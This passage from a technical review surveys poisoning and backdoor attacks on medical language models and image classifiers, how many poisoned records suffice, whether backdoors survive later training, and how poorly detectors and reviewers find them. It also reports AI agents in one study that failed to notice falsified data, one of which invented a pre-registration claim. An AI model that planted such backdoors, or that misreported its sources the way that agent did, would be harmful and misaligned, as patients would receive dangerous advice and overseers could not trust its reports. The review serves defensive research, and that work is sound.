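Fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining, and a hospital may well do it with its own records. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. For every poisoned example, they included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

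They fitted a formula to the results, with $k$ as the number of poisoned examples and $n$ as the size of the dataset:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and only about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas fit almost as well, so extending the curve to a billion examples would be unwise.

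The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on training settings that the attacker may not control. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, across datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. When the team changed the step size over a sixteenfold range, the number needed in the smallest dataset ranged from 20 with the largest steps to 90 with the smallest. The order of the data also mattered in the Llama experiments. Poison placed at the beginning mostly failed, because training on the clean examples that followed gradually undid its effect. Poison placed at the end worked if there were at least 100 poisoned examples, but it failed when the training program reduced the step size over time, as many do. Shuffling the data, which developers usually do, gave the attacker the best results.

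Capability tests were not useful for detecting the poisoning, because fine-tuning lowered scores more without poison than with it. On 100 questions from an easy science exam, the original Llama got 95% right, the model fine-tuned without poison 50%, and the poisoned one 75%.

### Fine-tuning models to give harmful medical advice

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* measured how much poisoned fine-tuning changes a model's advice on real patients. The researchers took 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a database of critical-care patients at a Boston hospital, and had GPT-4 shorten them. They used 1,000 for training and the other 200 for testing. For each patient, they generated a normal and a harmful answer on each of three matters. The harmful answers advised against the covid-19 vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin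 (a combination that can cause serious bleeding), or ordered a long list of unnecessary scans.

The table shows how often three of the models recommended each item after fine-tuning on normal or harmful answers. PMC-Llama is a model specialised in medicine.

| Model | Fine-tuning answers | Vaccine | Dangerous drug pair | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | normal | 99.5% | 0.5% | 49.5% |
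| GPT-4o | harmful | 20.4% | 60.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | normal | 100% | 5.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | harmful | 12.9% | 94.5% | 100% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | normal | 88.6% | 1.5% | 23.9% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | harmful | 2.5% | 74.1% | 84.6% |

The models fine-tuned on normal answers are a better comparison than the models as released, because some of the released models gave odd advice before any attack. Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine for only 8% of patients as released, but for 87% after normal fine-tuning.

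These models give harmful advice whenever a user asks about one of the three matters, without needing a secret trigger. The attacker also has a great deal of control, since in the paper's scenario they fine-tune a model and then offer it to others. This is closer to supplying a tampered product than to slipping a few records into a hospital's archive. When the researchers mixed harmful and normal answers in the training data, the models gave harmful advice more often as the share of harmful answers grew. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the answers were harmful.

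An attacker who controls a model's hidden instructions may not need to poison its training data. A malicious instruction alone cut GPT-4o's vaccine recommendations from 88.1% to 6.5%. PMC-Llama was the exception, because it follows instructions of any kind poorly. The instruction raised its use of the dangerous drug pair only from 2.5% to 11.4%, but the model was still vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning.

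The paper reports that poisoning had little or no effect on models' scores on three standard medical tests, and most of its figures support this. But GPT-4o fine-tuned on the harmful vaccine answers scored 69.9% on one test, compared with 73.6% after normal fine-tuning, a gap more than three times its standard error. A hospital could use the lower score as a warning only if it had a clean version of the same model for comparison.

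The same problem limits the paper's most promising clue, a shift in the model's weights. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B with low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that training adjusts while the original ones stay fixed. The largest values in these adapters rose as the share of harmful answers in the training data went from none to half to all. Shrinking the large values cut the attack's success on X-rays from 100% to 72% but had less effect on other tasks. Without a clean model for reference, nobody can say whether a given adapter's values are unusually large. Even unusually large values may not indicate malice, because a model has to change more to give answers far from its usual ones. A hospital that taught it an unusual but legitimate protocol might see the same shift.

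Rewording the user's question also lowered the attack's success rate on the poisoned GPT-4o, by 43 percentage points on average but by only 10 if the attacker had included reworded questions in the fine-tuning data. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to tell normal answers from harmful ones and reported an accuracy below 1%. This figure is hard to interpret, because guessing between two options should give about 50%. It may be the share of harmful answers that GPT-4 recognised.

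In an earlier and smaller study, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) attacked BioGPT, a language model trained on biomedical text. They tested it as released and after fine-tuning on 65,000 notes about breast-cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. In one attack, they trained it on answers that mentioned a drug of the attacker's choice, such as mesna instead of Tylenol for pain. In the other, they edited the model's weights directly, which produced clumsier text. The poisoned models named the planted drugs much more often than the clean models did. The researchers counted those mentions but did not measure whether the advice would have harmed a patient.

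### Competition from true statements

The two pretraining studies seem to disagree less once their results are in the same units.

| | Alber and colleagues | Souly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
| Training text | 104.7 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Poisoned tokens | about 1.05 million | about 420,000 |
| Poisoned documents | about 2,000 | 250 |
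| Share of tokens | 0.001% | 0.00016% |
| What the poison taught | false claims about vaccines | gibberish after a trigger |
| Result | almost 5% more harmful content | reliable gibberish |

Alber and colleagues used eight times as many poisoned documents in a smaller body of text, and got a much weaker effect. The competition described earlier may explain this, since clean text contradicts a false claim about vaccines but hardly ever contains a rare trigger phrase. If so, the absolute number of poisoned records should determine whether a backdoor forms, while the effect of false claims would depend on the poison's share of the documents on that topic. Its share of the whole dataset would be only a rough proxy for that.

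Neither team tested this inference, and the studies differ in other ways that could explain the gap. Gibberish is easy to detect, while harm has to be judged by a reviewer, and even a clean model produces some harmful text. Researchers could test the inference directly by planting the same number of false articles about two drugs, one that appears in thousands of accurate documents and one invented for the experiment. They would then add more clean text, about the drugs in some runs and about unrelated subjects in others. If competition from accurate documents explains the gap, adding more of them about a drug should weaken the false claim, while unrelated text should make little difference. Adding a trigger to the false articles about the well-known drug should again make a fixed number of them enough, however much clean text is added.

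Some existing results suggest the same. In the MIMIC-III experiments, the normal answers dealt with the same kind of question as the harmful ones and contradicted them, and the share of harmful answers mattered. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted comments in public discussions to make a model prefer one of two competing names. In a model with 65 million weights, the preference rose by 3.0 percentage points when the comments made up 0.001% of tokens, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%. A hundredfold increase in poison made the effect about six times as large, with no sudden jump like the one Souly and colleagues saw. But the number of comments rose along with their share, so this experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

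*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) gives further reason to doubt that counting poisoned examples is enough to predict whether an attack will work. It fine-tuned a model on poisoned examples that teach it to respond in German, mixed with clean sequences of numbers. With 50,000 poisoned and a million clean examples, the model responded in German 84.0% of the time. With poisoned examples alone, the rate never exceeded 2.0%. Adding clean data helped the attacker, perhaps partly because training was close to unstable when most of the examples were poisoned. The kind of clean data also mattered, because replacing all the number sequences with ordinary instructions and answers reduced the rate to zero.

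It is also unclear how to measure the amount of poison. Souly and colleagues counted documents, but Anthropic points out that an attacker who is sure of getting one web page into the training data could make it longer. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses similar backdoors (gibberish and a switch from English to French) and sets the amount of poison as a share of tokens. *Homeopathic Learning* found that one pass over a large dataset and ten passes over a small one gave similar results if the number of updates was the same, which fits Souly and colleagues' suspicion about the number of updates.

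### What later training does to the poison

A language model goes through further training before a hospital uses it, and this may remove the effect of the poison. In the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues put the poisoned examples first and then continued with clean ones. After 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor almost never worked, no matter how many poisoned examples they had used. In the Pythia experiments, where training continued on ordinary pretraining text, the backdoor faded much more slowly. How fast it faded depended on how the team had mixed in the poison, even among backdoors that had all worked almost perfectly at first.

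They also ran a small imitation of alignment training, the stage in which developers teach a model to behave acceptably. Switching to German stood in for bad behaviour, so they trained the models to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia. This test favours the defender because the training directly targets the behaviour the attacker planted. A hospital that fine-tunes a poisoned model on its own notes would not know which behaviour to correct.

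Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether backdoors survive realistic training of this kind, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived such training, while one that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but they planted theirs after pretraining.

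*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) comes closer to the missing test. It poisoned pretraining data to plant a backdoor in models that carry out tasks as agents as well as answering questions. It then followed the backdoor through fine-tuning on example answers, then training on preferences between answers, and finally reinforcement learning. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the trigger worked on 0.2% of prompts straight after pretraining, 22.5% after fine-tuning and 20.0% after reinforcement learning. A test of the pretrained model would have found almost no sign of the backdoor, probably because the model could not yet carry out the tasks in which it appears.

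These percentages count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts triggers the behaviour, so the chance on a single attempt could be far lower. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the last stage. The smallest training set in the study had 15 billion tokens, and 0.01% of that is 1.5 million tokens, more than three times the amount of poison that was enough to make models produce gibberish. More complicated behaviour may therefore need more poison, as Anthropic had thought possible, though each result comes from a single training run.

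False claims and preferences learned from poisoned data fade unevenly under fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights. Alber and colleagues used a higher dose of poison, 0.1%, in a model with 4 billion weights. Fine-tuning it on 16,407 medical questions and answers produced no significant drop in harmful output, though the result does not rule out a modest one.

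### Backdoors in medical images

The best evidence for a constant number of poisoned examples comes from text with a rare trigger phrase. Medical images may behave differently, because clean scans vary even where an attacker would put a patch. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) planted backdoors in two image classifiers and tested ways to detect them. One classifier was trained on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-ray images, and the other on CIFAR-10. The researchers poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images, included unpoisoned controls, and repeated every setting five times.

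They measured success only on new images from outside the attacker's target class, because images already in that class would have counted as successes even without the backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the backdoor worked on 98.9% of the X-rays and 91.7% of the CIFAR-10 images. At 10%, it worked on 100.0% and 97.2%, but accuracy on clean X-rays fell below that of the unpoisoned model, which might have alerted a developer.

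The study gives its results only by poisoning rate. PneumoniaMNIST has 4,708 training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, so if the researchers used both in full, a 1% rate means about 47 poisoned X-rays and 500 poisoned photographs. One person could plant 47 X-rays. Each training set stayed the same size, so the number and rate of poisoned images rose together, and the experiment can't show which one mattered.

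To separate them, researchers would have to plant the same 47 images in larger and larger archives, as Souly and colleagues did with documents. Seddik and Seddik's two-cloud model predicts that the attacker would then need a stronger trigger. The poisoning rate in Abtahi and colleagues' hypothetical scenario is a fortieth of the lowest rate in this experiment.

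## Tests of methods for finding poisoned records

Suppose 250 of the million X-rays in an archive are poisoned. A hospital checks the archive with a detector that flags 90% of poisoned records (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of clean ones (its specificity). The detector flags 225 poisoned records and misses 25. It also flags 1% of the 999,750 clean records, or about 10,000. Only about 2% of the flagged records are poisoned, and checking them all at five minutes each takes about 850 hours.

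If the archive grows tenfold and the attacker adds nothing, the false alarms grow tenfold too.

| | One million records | Ten million records |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records flagged | 225 | 225 |
| Clean records flagged | about 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Time to review | 850 hours | 8,350 hours |

Reviewing the flagged records would take 850 hours, about five months' work for one person, while reading the whole archive at the same pace would take 83,000 hours. A company that sells its model to hundreds of hospitals could afford the shorter review. The workload depends far more on the detector's specificity than on its sensitivity. At 99.99% specificity, the detector would flag only about 100 clean records, and about 70% of the flagged records would be poisoned.

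The hospital could also skip the review and delete every flagged record, losing only 1% of its clean data. That does little harm if the false alarms are spread evenly across the archive. But a detector that looks for unusual records will probably flag those from patients with rare diseases or from uncommon scanners, where the model already has few examples.

Either way, 25 poisoned records remain. That may be too few for some attacks, since 100 poisoned documents had no effect on Souly and colleagues' language models. But about 47 poisoned images were enough to attack a small X-ray classifier. An attacker who expects the detector can also plant 2,500 records so that about 250 survive, although an insider adding them one at a time would be more likely to be noticed.

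The calculation assumes that the detector works equally well no matter how rare the poison is and that reviewers recognise every poisoned record they see. Neither assumption holds up well in experiments.

### Looking for poison in a model's activations

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested two well-known detection methods on the backdoored X-ray and photograph classifiers described in the previous section. Both methods begin by training a model on the suspect data. As an image passes through the model, each layer turns it into a list of numbers called activations. The model may give a clean X-ray and a poisoned one the same diagnosis, but base the first on the lung and the second on the trigger, and the activations may show this difference.

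Tran, Li and Mądry introduced *spectral signatures* in 2018. The method handles the records of one label at a time:

1. Collect the activations of all records with that label and subtract their average.
2. Find the direction in which the activations vary most.
3. Measure how far each record lies from the average along that direction, and square the distance.
4. Treat the records with the highest scores as suspects.

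As a formula, the score of record $i$ is

$$s_i = \big((a_i - \bar a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $a_i$ is the record's activations, $\bar a$ is the average for its label and $v$ is the direction of greatest variation. The method works if the trigger moves all the poisoned records the same way and so creates that direction.

The direction of greatest variance, $v$, points along the trigger only if a large enough share of the label's records are poisoned. Suppose clean activations have a standard deviation of 1 in their most variable direction, and the trigger moves a record's activations by 10 in another direction. If a share $c$ of the records with that label are poisoned, the trigger adds a variance of $100\,c(1-c)$. At 5% this is 4.75, well above the clean variance of 1, so $v$ points along the trigger. But 250 poisoned images among 500,000 labelled "no finding" add only 0.05. Then $v$ follows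 some ordinary difference between patients, and the poisoned images don't stand out.

The method also fails when the poison is very common. If half the records with a label are poisoned, the average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so both get the same scores. A rare disease with 250 real images would reach that point with 250 poisoned ones, even in an archive of a million images.

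*Activation clustering*, which Chen and colleagues introduced the same year, also handles one label at a time. It compresses each record's activations (to ten numbers in Tamang's version), then uses k-means to split the records into two groups. K-means places two centres, assigns each record to the nearer one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps. The method treats the smaller group as suspect. Because k-means produces two groups even from clean records, Tamang ignores the smaller group if it contains more than 35% of the label's records.

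To combine the methods, Tamang ranked the spectral scores within each label and averaged each record's rank with its clustering result (1 if flagged, 0 if not). The table shows averages over five runs. AUROC measures how well the scores separate poisoned images from clean ones.

| Data and poisoning rate | Poison's share of its label | Spectral AUROC | Clustering sensitivity | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
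| X-rays, 1% | 3.7% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays, 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays, 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| Photographs, 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| Photographs, 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| Photographs, 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

The spectral method worked better on X-rays than its AUROCs in the table suggest. Ranking the scores within each label limits the AUROC, because some images rank high even in the label without poison. If every poisoned X-ray had scored above every clean one with the same label, the AUROC would still have been only 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900. The measured values are almost identical to these, so the method must have separated poisoned from clean X-rays with the same label nearly perfectly.

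Combining the methods did not clearly improve on clustering alone. In one run with 235 poisoned X-rays, clustering found all of them without a false alarm. A stricter rule, which also required a spectral score in the top tenth for the label, found only 145, about the most it could flag among the label's 1,449 images.

With 10% of the photographs poisoned, the backdoor almost always worked, but both methods failed. Clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any run. Half of the images with the attacker's label were poisoned, so an accurate split would have put about half of them in each group, above the 35% limit. Tamang does not explain why the spectral method failed, but an average midway between the clean and poisoned images would cause this. Counting the images in each class would have revealed the attack, because it doubled the size of one of ten classes that had been equal. Diagnoses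 in a hospital archive have no such fixed proportions, though a sudden rise in one might still attract attention.

The number of false alarms on clean data also varied widely. Clustering raised none on the unpoisoned X-rays. On the unpoisoned photographs it raised none in three runs, but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images in the other two. Each flagged set could be a single natural subgroup of one 5,000-image class, small enough to fall under the 35% limit. If clustering flagged the same share of an archive of a million records, reviewers would have at least 30,000 clean records to check.

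The X-ray results are good, but the attack was easy to detect because it used a solid white patch and the attacker did nothing to evade detection. Poisoned images always made up at least 3.7% of the images with their label, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the methods would find 250 poisoned images among hundreds of thousands. Other researchers have designed triggers hidden in an image's frequency pattern to get past such defences in medical imaging, but Tamang did not test them.

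### Trigger words in medical text

An ordinary clinical word in medical notes can trigger a backdoor. In *SCOUT*, Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025) planted three such backdoors. The word "fever" pushed a diagnosis model towards hypertension, and the name of a fictional app pushed a mental-health classifier towards "psychologically healthy". Words about eyesight led a chatbot to recommend a particular clinic.

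Many earlier detectors look for words that seem out of place. One of them, ONION, cut the success rate of nonsense-word triggers from 100% to 4.6% in one sentiment classifier. But the word "fever" belongs in a medical note, and a backdoor triggered by it still worked 51% to 73% of the time after ONION was applied.

SCOUT looks for words with unusual influence instead. It trains a small temporary model on part of the suspect data, then goes through the texts that have the suspect label. It removes each word $w$ from a text $x$ in turn and records how much the model's score $f$ for that label falls:

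$$S(w, x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } w)$$

A word's influence is the average over all the texts that contain it. SCOUT deletes the texts with that label that contain the most influential words, and the developer trains the final model on the rest. SCOUT added 19% to 32% to training time.

| Trigger | Models tested | Attack success without a defence | Attack success after SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
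| Fictional app name | 3 | 95–100% | 25–44% |
| "Fever" | 3 | 69–96% | 25–31% |
| Words about eyesight | 7 | 31–100% | 0–52% |

SCOUT weakened the backdoors but removed only one of the 13 completely. At least one other method did better in 3 of the 13 tests, although Afane and colleagues write that SCOUT consistently beats the others. Clean accuracy changed by less than 2.5 percentage points in five of the six classifier tests. In the sixth it rose from 78.8% to 93.9%, which is hard to explain and may be an error.

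Whoever runs the method also needs to know which label to suspect, so a hospital with 22 possible diagnoses would have to run it on each one. Every run would delete some texts, because some words always rank as the most influential, and in clean data those words would often name real symptoms of the disease. SCOUT is less effective against triggers that don't depend on a single word. When the trigger was a Biblical style of writing, the backdoors in the sentiment classifiers still worked 42% and 67% of the time.

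Afane and colleagues poisoned 5% to 10% of the training data, at least 200 times the rate in the opening example. They leave testing SCOUT against attackers who know about it to future research. Such an attacker might spread the trigger over several common words, so that removing any one of them changes little.

### Poison without a trigger

False medical claims can poison a model without a trigger. The closest test of detecting such poison used models that write code from a description. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) studied an attack that replaced safe code in the training data with code that did the same job but contained a security flaw. The attack left the descriptions unchanged, much as an attacker might leave a medical question unchanged but make its answer harmful.

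Improta measured detection with the *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The best scores were 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering, both with 20% of the data poisoned. At 0.34, spectral signatures found a quarter of the poisoned examples, and half of the examples they flagged were clean. At a 5% poisoning rate, their best score was 0.19. On clean data, one version of activation clustering wrongly flagged 61% of the examples.

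Without a trigger, the poisoned examples share no feature that would shift their activations in the same direction. The three models were small, and one wrote poor code, so larger models might separate the examples better. Still, the result suggests that success with white patches on X-rays may not carry over to false claims in text.

Semgrep, a simpler tool that checks code against rules for known security flaws and does not need a trained model, did better. At a 5% poisoning rate it found 35 of 60 poisoned examples (58%), with 80 false alarms. At 20% it found 149 of 240 (62%), with 38 false alarms. Its sensitivity barely changed, but its F1 score rose from 0.40 to 0.70, mainly because there were more poisoned examples to find and less clean code to flag by mistake.

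Semgrep flagged 91 of 1,200 clean examples. At similar rates, it would find about 150 of the 250 poisoned records in a million and raise about 76,000 false alarms. Medicine has some comparable rules, such as lists of drugs that patients must not take together, but no one can use a list to determine whether a shadow on a particular X-ray is a tumour.

### Human and AI reviewers

After a detector flags records, someone must still recognise which ones are poisoned. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked two PhD candidates in medicine to find poisoned texts in a pool of 200. A language model had rewritten the poisoned texts to be misleading but clinically plausible.

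| Poisoned texts in the pool | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 2 (1%) | 0.087 |
| 5 (2.5%) | 0.231 |
| 10 (5%) | 0.370 |
| 20 (10%) | 0.486 |

A reader who flagged 21 texts and caught one of the two poisoned ones would score 0.087. The readers had some skill, because they scored higher than they would have by flagging all 200 texts (0.020 in the first test and 0.182 in the last). The scores are rough because there were only two readers, and neither was a practising specialist. A radiologist who could compare each report with its X-ray might do much better.

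In the opening calculation, about 2.2% of the flagged records were poisoned, close to the figure in the second row of the table. If reviewers did no better than these readers, they would miss many of the 225 poisoned records or discard many clean ones. The 850 hours of review would then provide much less protection than the detector's 90% sensitivity suggests.

AI systems don't necessarily notice more just because they can read faster. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) gave research tasks to three AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The topics included hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, but none was medical. For each topic, the researchers had placed a falsified dataset where the agents could find it, with a description that supported the false result. The agents analysed this data and did not train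 on it.

The agents downloaded the falsified dataset in 84% of 450 runs but flagged tampering in only 27 runs (6%). Most of those flags were partial, because the agent noticed something wrong but blamed poor methods or reporting. In one run, an agent claimed that the false dataset came from a pre-registered study, a claim that did not appear even in the dataset's description.

Nobody had told the agents to look for tampering, so these runs measured what they notice unprompted. In a second set of 450 runs, Gyevnár and colleagues told some agents to be rigorous and critical, which raised detection to 31%. Others also had to carry out five checks:

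- whether credible publications had used the dataset
- how many downloads and other signs of use it had
- whether its statistics looked odd
- whether it agreed with related datasets
- whether someone might have manipulated it

Detection rose to 77%, and the agents never ended a run by stating the false conclusion without a caveat. They still used the falsified data in 40% of runs.

Disagreement with other datasets and unusual statistics best predicted that an agent would rate the falsified data as high-risk. A hospital could check for both in an archive it receives from outside. These checks would be better at detecting a wholly falsified dataset than 250 false records in a million, which would hardly change the averages. Download counts are weaker evidence because attackers can inflate them. Before relying on such an audit, a hospital would need to know how often the audit rejects genuine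 data.

### Poisoned retrieval stores

Some medical systems look up similar cases in a database of images and reports before they answer. Deleting the records an attacker has planted there ends the attack, but someone has to find them first.

Yang and colleagues planted records in such stores and tried seven filters on one store of chest X-rays. Without a filter, 75.9% of queries returned at least one planted record among their top five results. The best filter, which removed records whose image and text did not seem to match, lowered this to 57.9%. The other six left it between 70% and 76%.

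Several of the filters looked for outliers, but the attack made the planted images resemble typical X-rays in the store. A filter that removes outliers is then more likely to delete a rare genuine case than a planted one. Spectral signatures and activation clustering could fail similarly if an attacker designed poisoned training records to produce ordinary activations.

Retrieving a planted record doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Across the models and tasks that Yang and colleagues tested, the attack lowered performance by an average of 8.78%, but by much more on queries that retrieved a planted record.

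### Outvoting the poison

A developer can also limit the effect of poisoned records without finding them. In *partitioned training*, the developer divides the archive into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part, so a planted record can affect only one model. An attacker who plants 250 records can corrupt at most 250 models.

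A corrupted model can move one vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. To guarantee that 250 poisoned records cannot change the result, the lead without them must be more than 500 votes. That takes at least 501 models, even if they all agree. With 1,001 models and two possible answers, at least 751 must agree.

Unlike detection, this method benefits from a larger archive. If the archive grows from one million records to ten million, each of the 501 models learns from about 20,000 records instead of about 2,000, and the number of models needed to outvote 250 poisoned records stays the same. Training may take no more computing in total than training a single model, since each record goes to only one model, but every prediction requires running all 501.

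The main difficulty is accuracy, because a model trained on 2,000 X-rays is usually worse than one trained on a million. If the archive contains only 300 images of a rare disease, at least 201 of the models will be trained without any. The vote may then be stable but wrong, because the guarantee is only that the planted records did not change the answer. The guarantee itself fails if all the models start from the same pretrained network and that network contains a backdoor. For large language models, training 501 copies from scratch on separate pieces of the text is hardly realistic. Smaller text classifiers are a more plausible use, and Afane and colleagues cite a provable defence for them called TextGuard, which also trains several models.

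A hospital could use fewer models by dividing the archive by who submitted each record, as far as privacy rules allow. An insider who planted all 250 records from one account would then corrupt only one model, and three unanimous models would be enough to outvote it. Someone with access to many accounts could still defeat this defense.

### Checking a language model's answers

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues proposed a screen that compares each medical claim in an answer with a *knowledge graph*, a network of medical concepts joined by relationships such as "may treat" or "may cause". The graph has 21,706 concepts and 416,302 statements.

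First, GPT-4 extracts the claims from an answer and writes each as an origin, a relationship and a target, such as "metoprolol, may treat, asthma". A second model, trained on searches of the medical literature, finds the closest matching terms in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". The program then checks whether the graph contains the matched statement, and reverses the result if the claim was negative ("does not treat"). It treats a claim that fails the check as potentially harmful.

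The screen had 91.9% sensitivity, 80.3% precision and an F1 score of 0.857 on whole passages. Its F1 score was 0.805 on single claims and 0.993 on simulated claims built from the graph's own statements, so most of the errors probably come from handling ordinary writing and from gaps in the graph.

The precision would be much lower in normal use. The passage figures and the reported accuracy of 78.1% together imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen also flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. If 5% of a model's answers were harmful, out of 1,000 answers the screen would catch 46 of the 50 harmful ones and flag more than 500 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its warnings would be right.

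This is the same base-rate problem as in the archive, but a false alarm may matter less here. The program could show a flagged answer with a warning or send it to a pharmacist, and the model loses no training data. The screen also doesn't depend on the model's weights, so a developer can keep using it when a new version replaces the old one. However, it doesn't protect against a backdoor in an X-ray classifier, because the classifier gives a diagnosis for one patient rather than a general claim that a graph could contain.

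Even for text, the graph can check only the kinds of statement it contains. A claim about a new treatment fails the check until someone adds the treatment to the graph. The true statement that ibuprofen treats pain passes even when the patient has kidney disease and should not take the drug. The results also depend on which graph is used. Alber and colleagues also tried the Unified Medical Language System, a large American vocabulary of medical terms, but it contained only about 11% of the true, harmless relationships and had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy.

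The graph that worked better came from software that extracted statements from PubMed articles and abstracts. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that an attacker who corrupts enough of the scientific literature could also corrupt the graphs built from it. The screen would then approve the same false claims the model had learned.

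## Experiments across models and model versions

An update changes the model that existing attacks were prepared on and that the hospital's defences were set up to protect. To measure how well an attack still works after such a change, researchers usually prepare it on one model and test it on another. Most medical experiments use pairs of models trained side by side, which only roughly approximate an old release and its successor.

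### Shared pretraining, architecture and data

*Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2021) tested how attacks transfer between models on three tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease in 88,702 retinal photographs, 14 findings in 112,120 chest X-rays, and cancer spread in 327,680 small images of lymph-node tissue. The study used two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, with some networks pretrained on ImageNet and others trained from random weights.

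The attacker in these experiments can't query the target model, so they prepare altered images on a surrogate. Each pixel could change by up to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or two to three grey levels. Bortsova and colleagues chose this limit because the changes still looked subtle to them, but they suggest that medical experts judge this in a blinded study. As a control, they randomly shuffled the same changes across each image, and this barely affected the classifiers.

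The table gives the target's AUROC, averaged over two attacks (the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent) and both designs. The surrogate and the target were trained on the same images.

| Models | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random start, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
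| Both random, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both pretrained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Both random, different designs | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the classifier usually scores a diseased image below a healthy one. An AUROC of 0.00 means the attack has reversed the ranking almost completely.

Shared pretraining made attacks on retinal photographs and X-rays transfer much better, even between different designs, but it made attacks on tissue images transfer less well. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that transfer increased most where pretraining had most improved performance on unaltered images. They suggest that those networks had kept more of what they learned from ImageNet, which is plausible, but the pattern comes from only three tasks.

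An attacker who guesses wrong about the pretraining loses much of this advantage. Pretrained retinal classifiers still had an AUROC of 0.80 when the surrogate had the same architecture but randomly initialized weights. Attackers can usually guess correctly, though, because ImageNet pretraining is common in medical imaging.

Bortsova and colleagues also trained surrogates on images that the target had never seen. When the surrogate and target shared an architecture and were both randomly initialized, the AUROC of the attacked retinal classifiers was 0.44 if the surrogate was trained on the target's own images, 0.56 if it was trained on a separate set of the same size, and 0.75 if that set was half as large. For tissue images, the AUROC rose from 0.41 to 0.67 with a separate set of the same size, and halving that set made little further difference.

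Private data gave much less protection when the models shared their pretraining. In one test, the target models were trained on a small dataset (about 3,900 images for the retinal photographs) and the surrogates on a separate dataset ten times as large. The attack cut the AUROC of pretrained retinal classifiers from 0.88 to 0.13. Randomly initialized ones dropped only from 0.61 to 0.60, but they had barely worked before the attack. The pretrained X-ray and tissue classifiers fell much less, from 0.69 to 0.58 and from 0.79 to 0.73, respectively.

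### Universal perturbations from everyday photographs

An attacker who has a medical model's weights may not need medical images to attack it. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) used 100,000 everyday photographs to compute universal perturbations for classifiers of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. All the classifiers were fine-tuned ImageNet networks. Because fine-tuning changes such networks only slightly, the researchers expected a pattern that disrupts them on photographs to disrupt them on medical images too.

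For the Inception-v3 classifiers, a pattern with about 4% of the overall magnitude of a typical image changed the answer on about 80% of skin images and 50% of X-rays. The X-ray figure understates the harm because the pattern pushed most images towards "normal", and half the test X-rays were already normal, so their answers would mostly stay the same. The changed answers were therefore mainly missed pneumonias.

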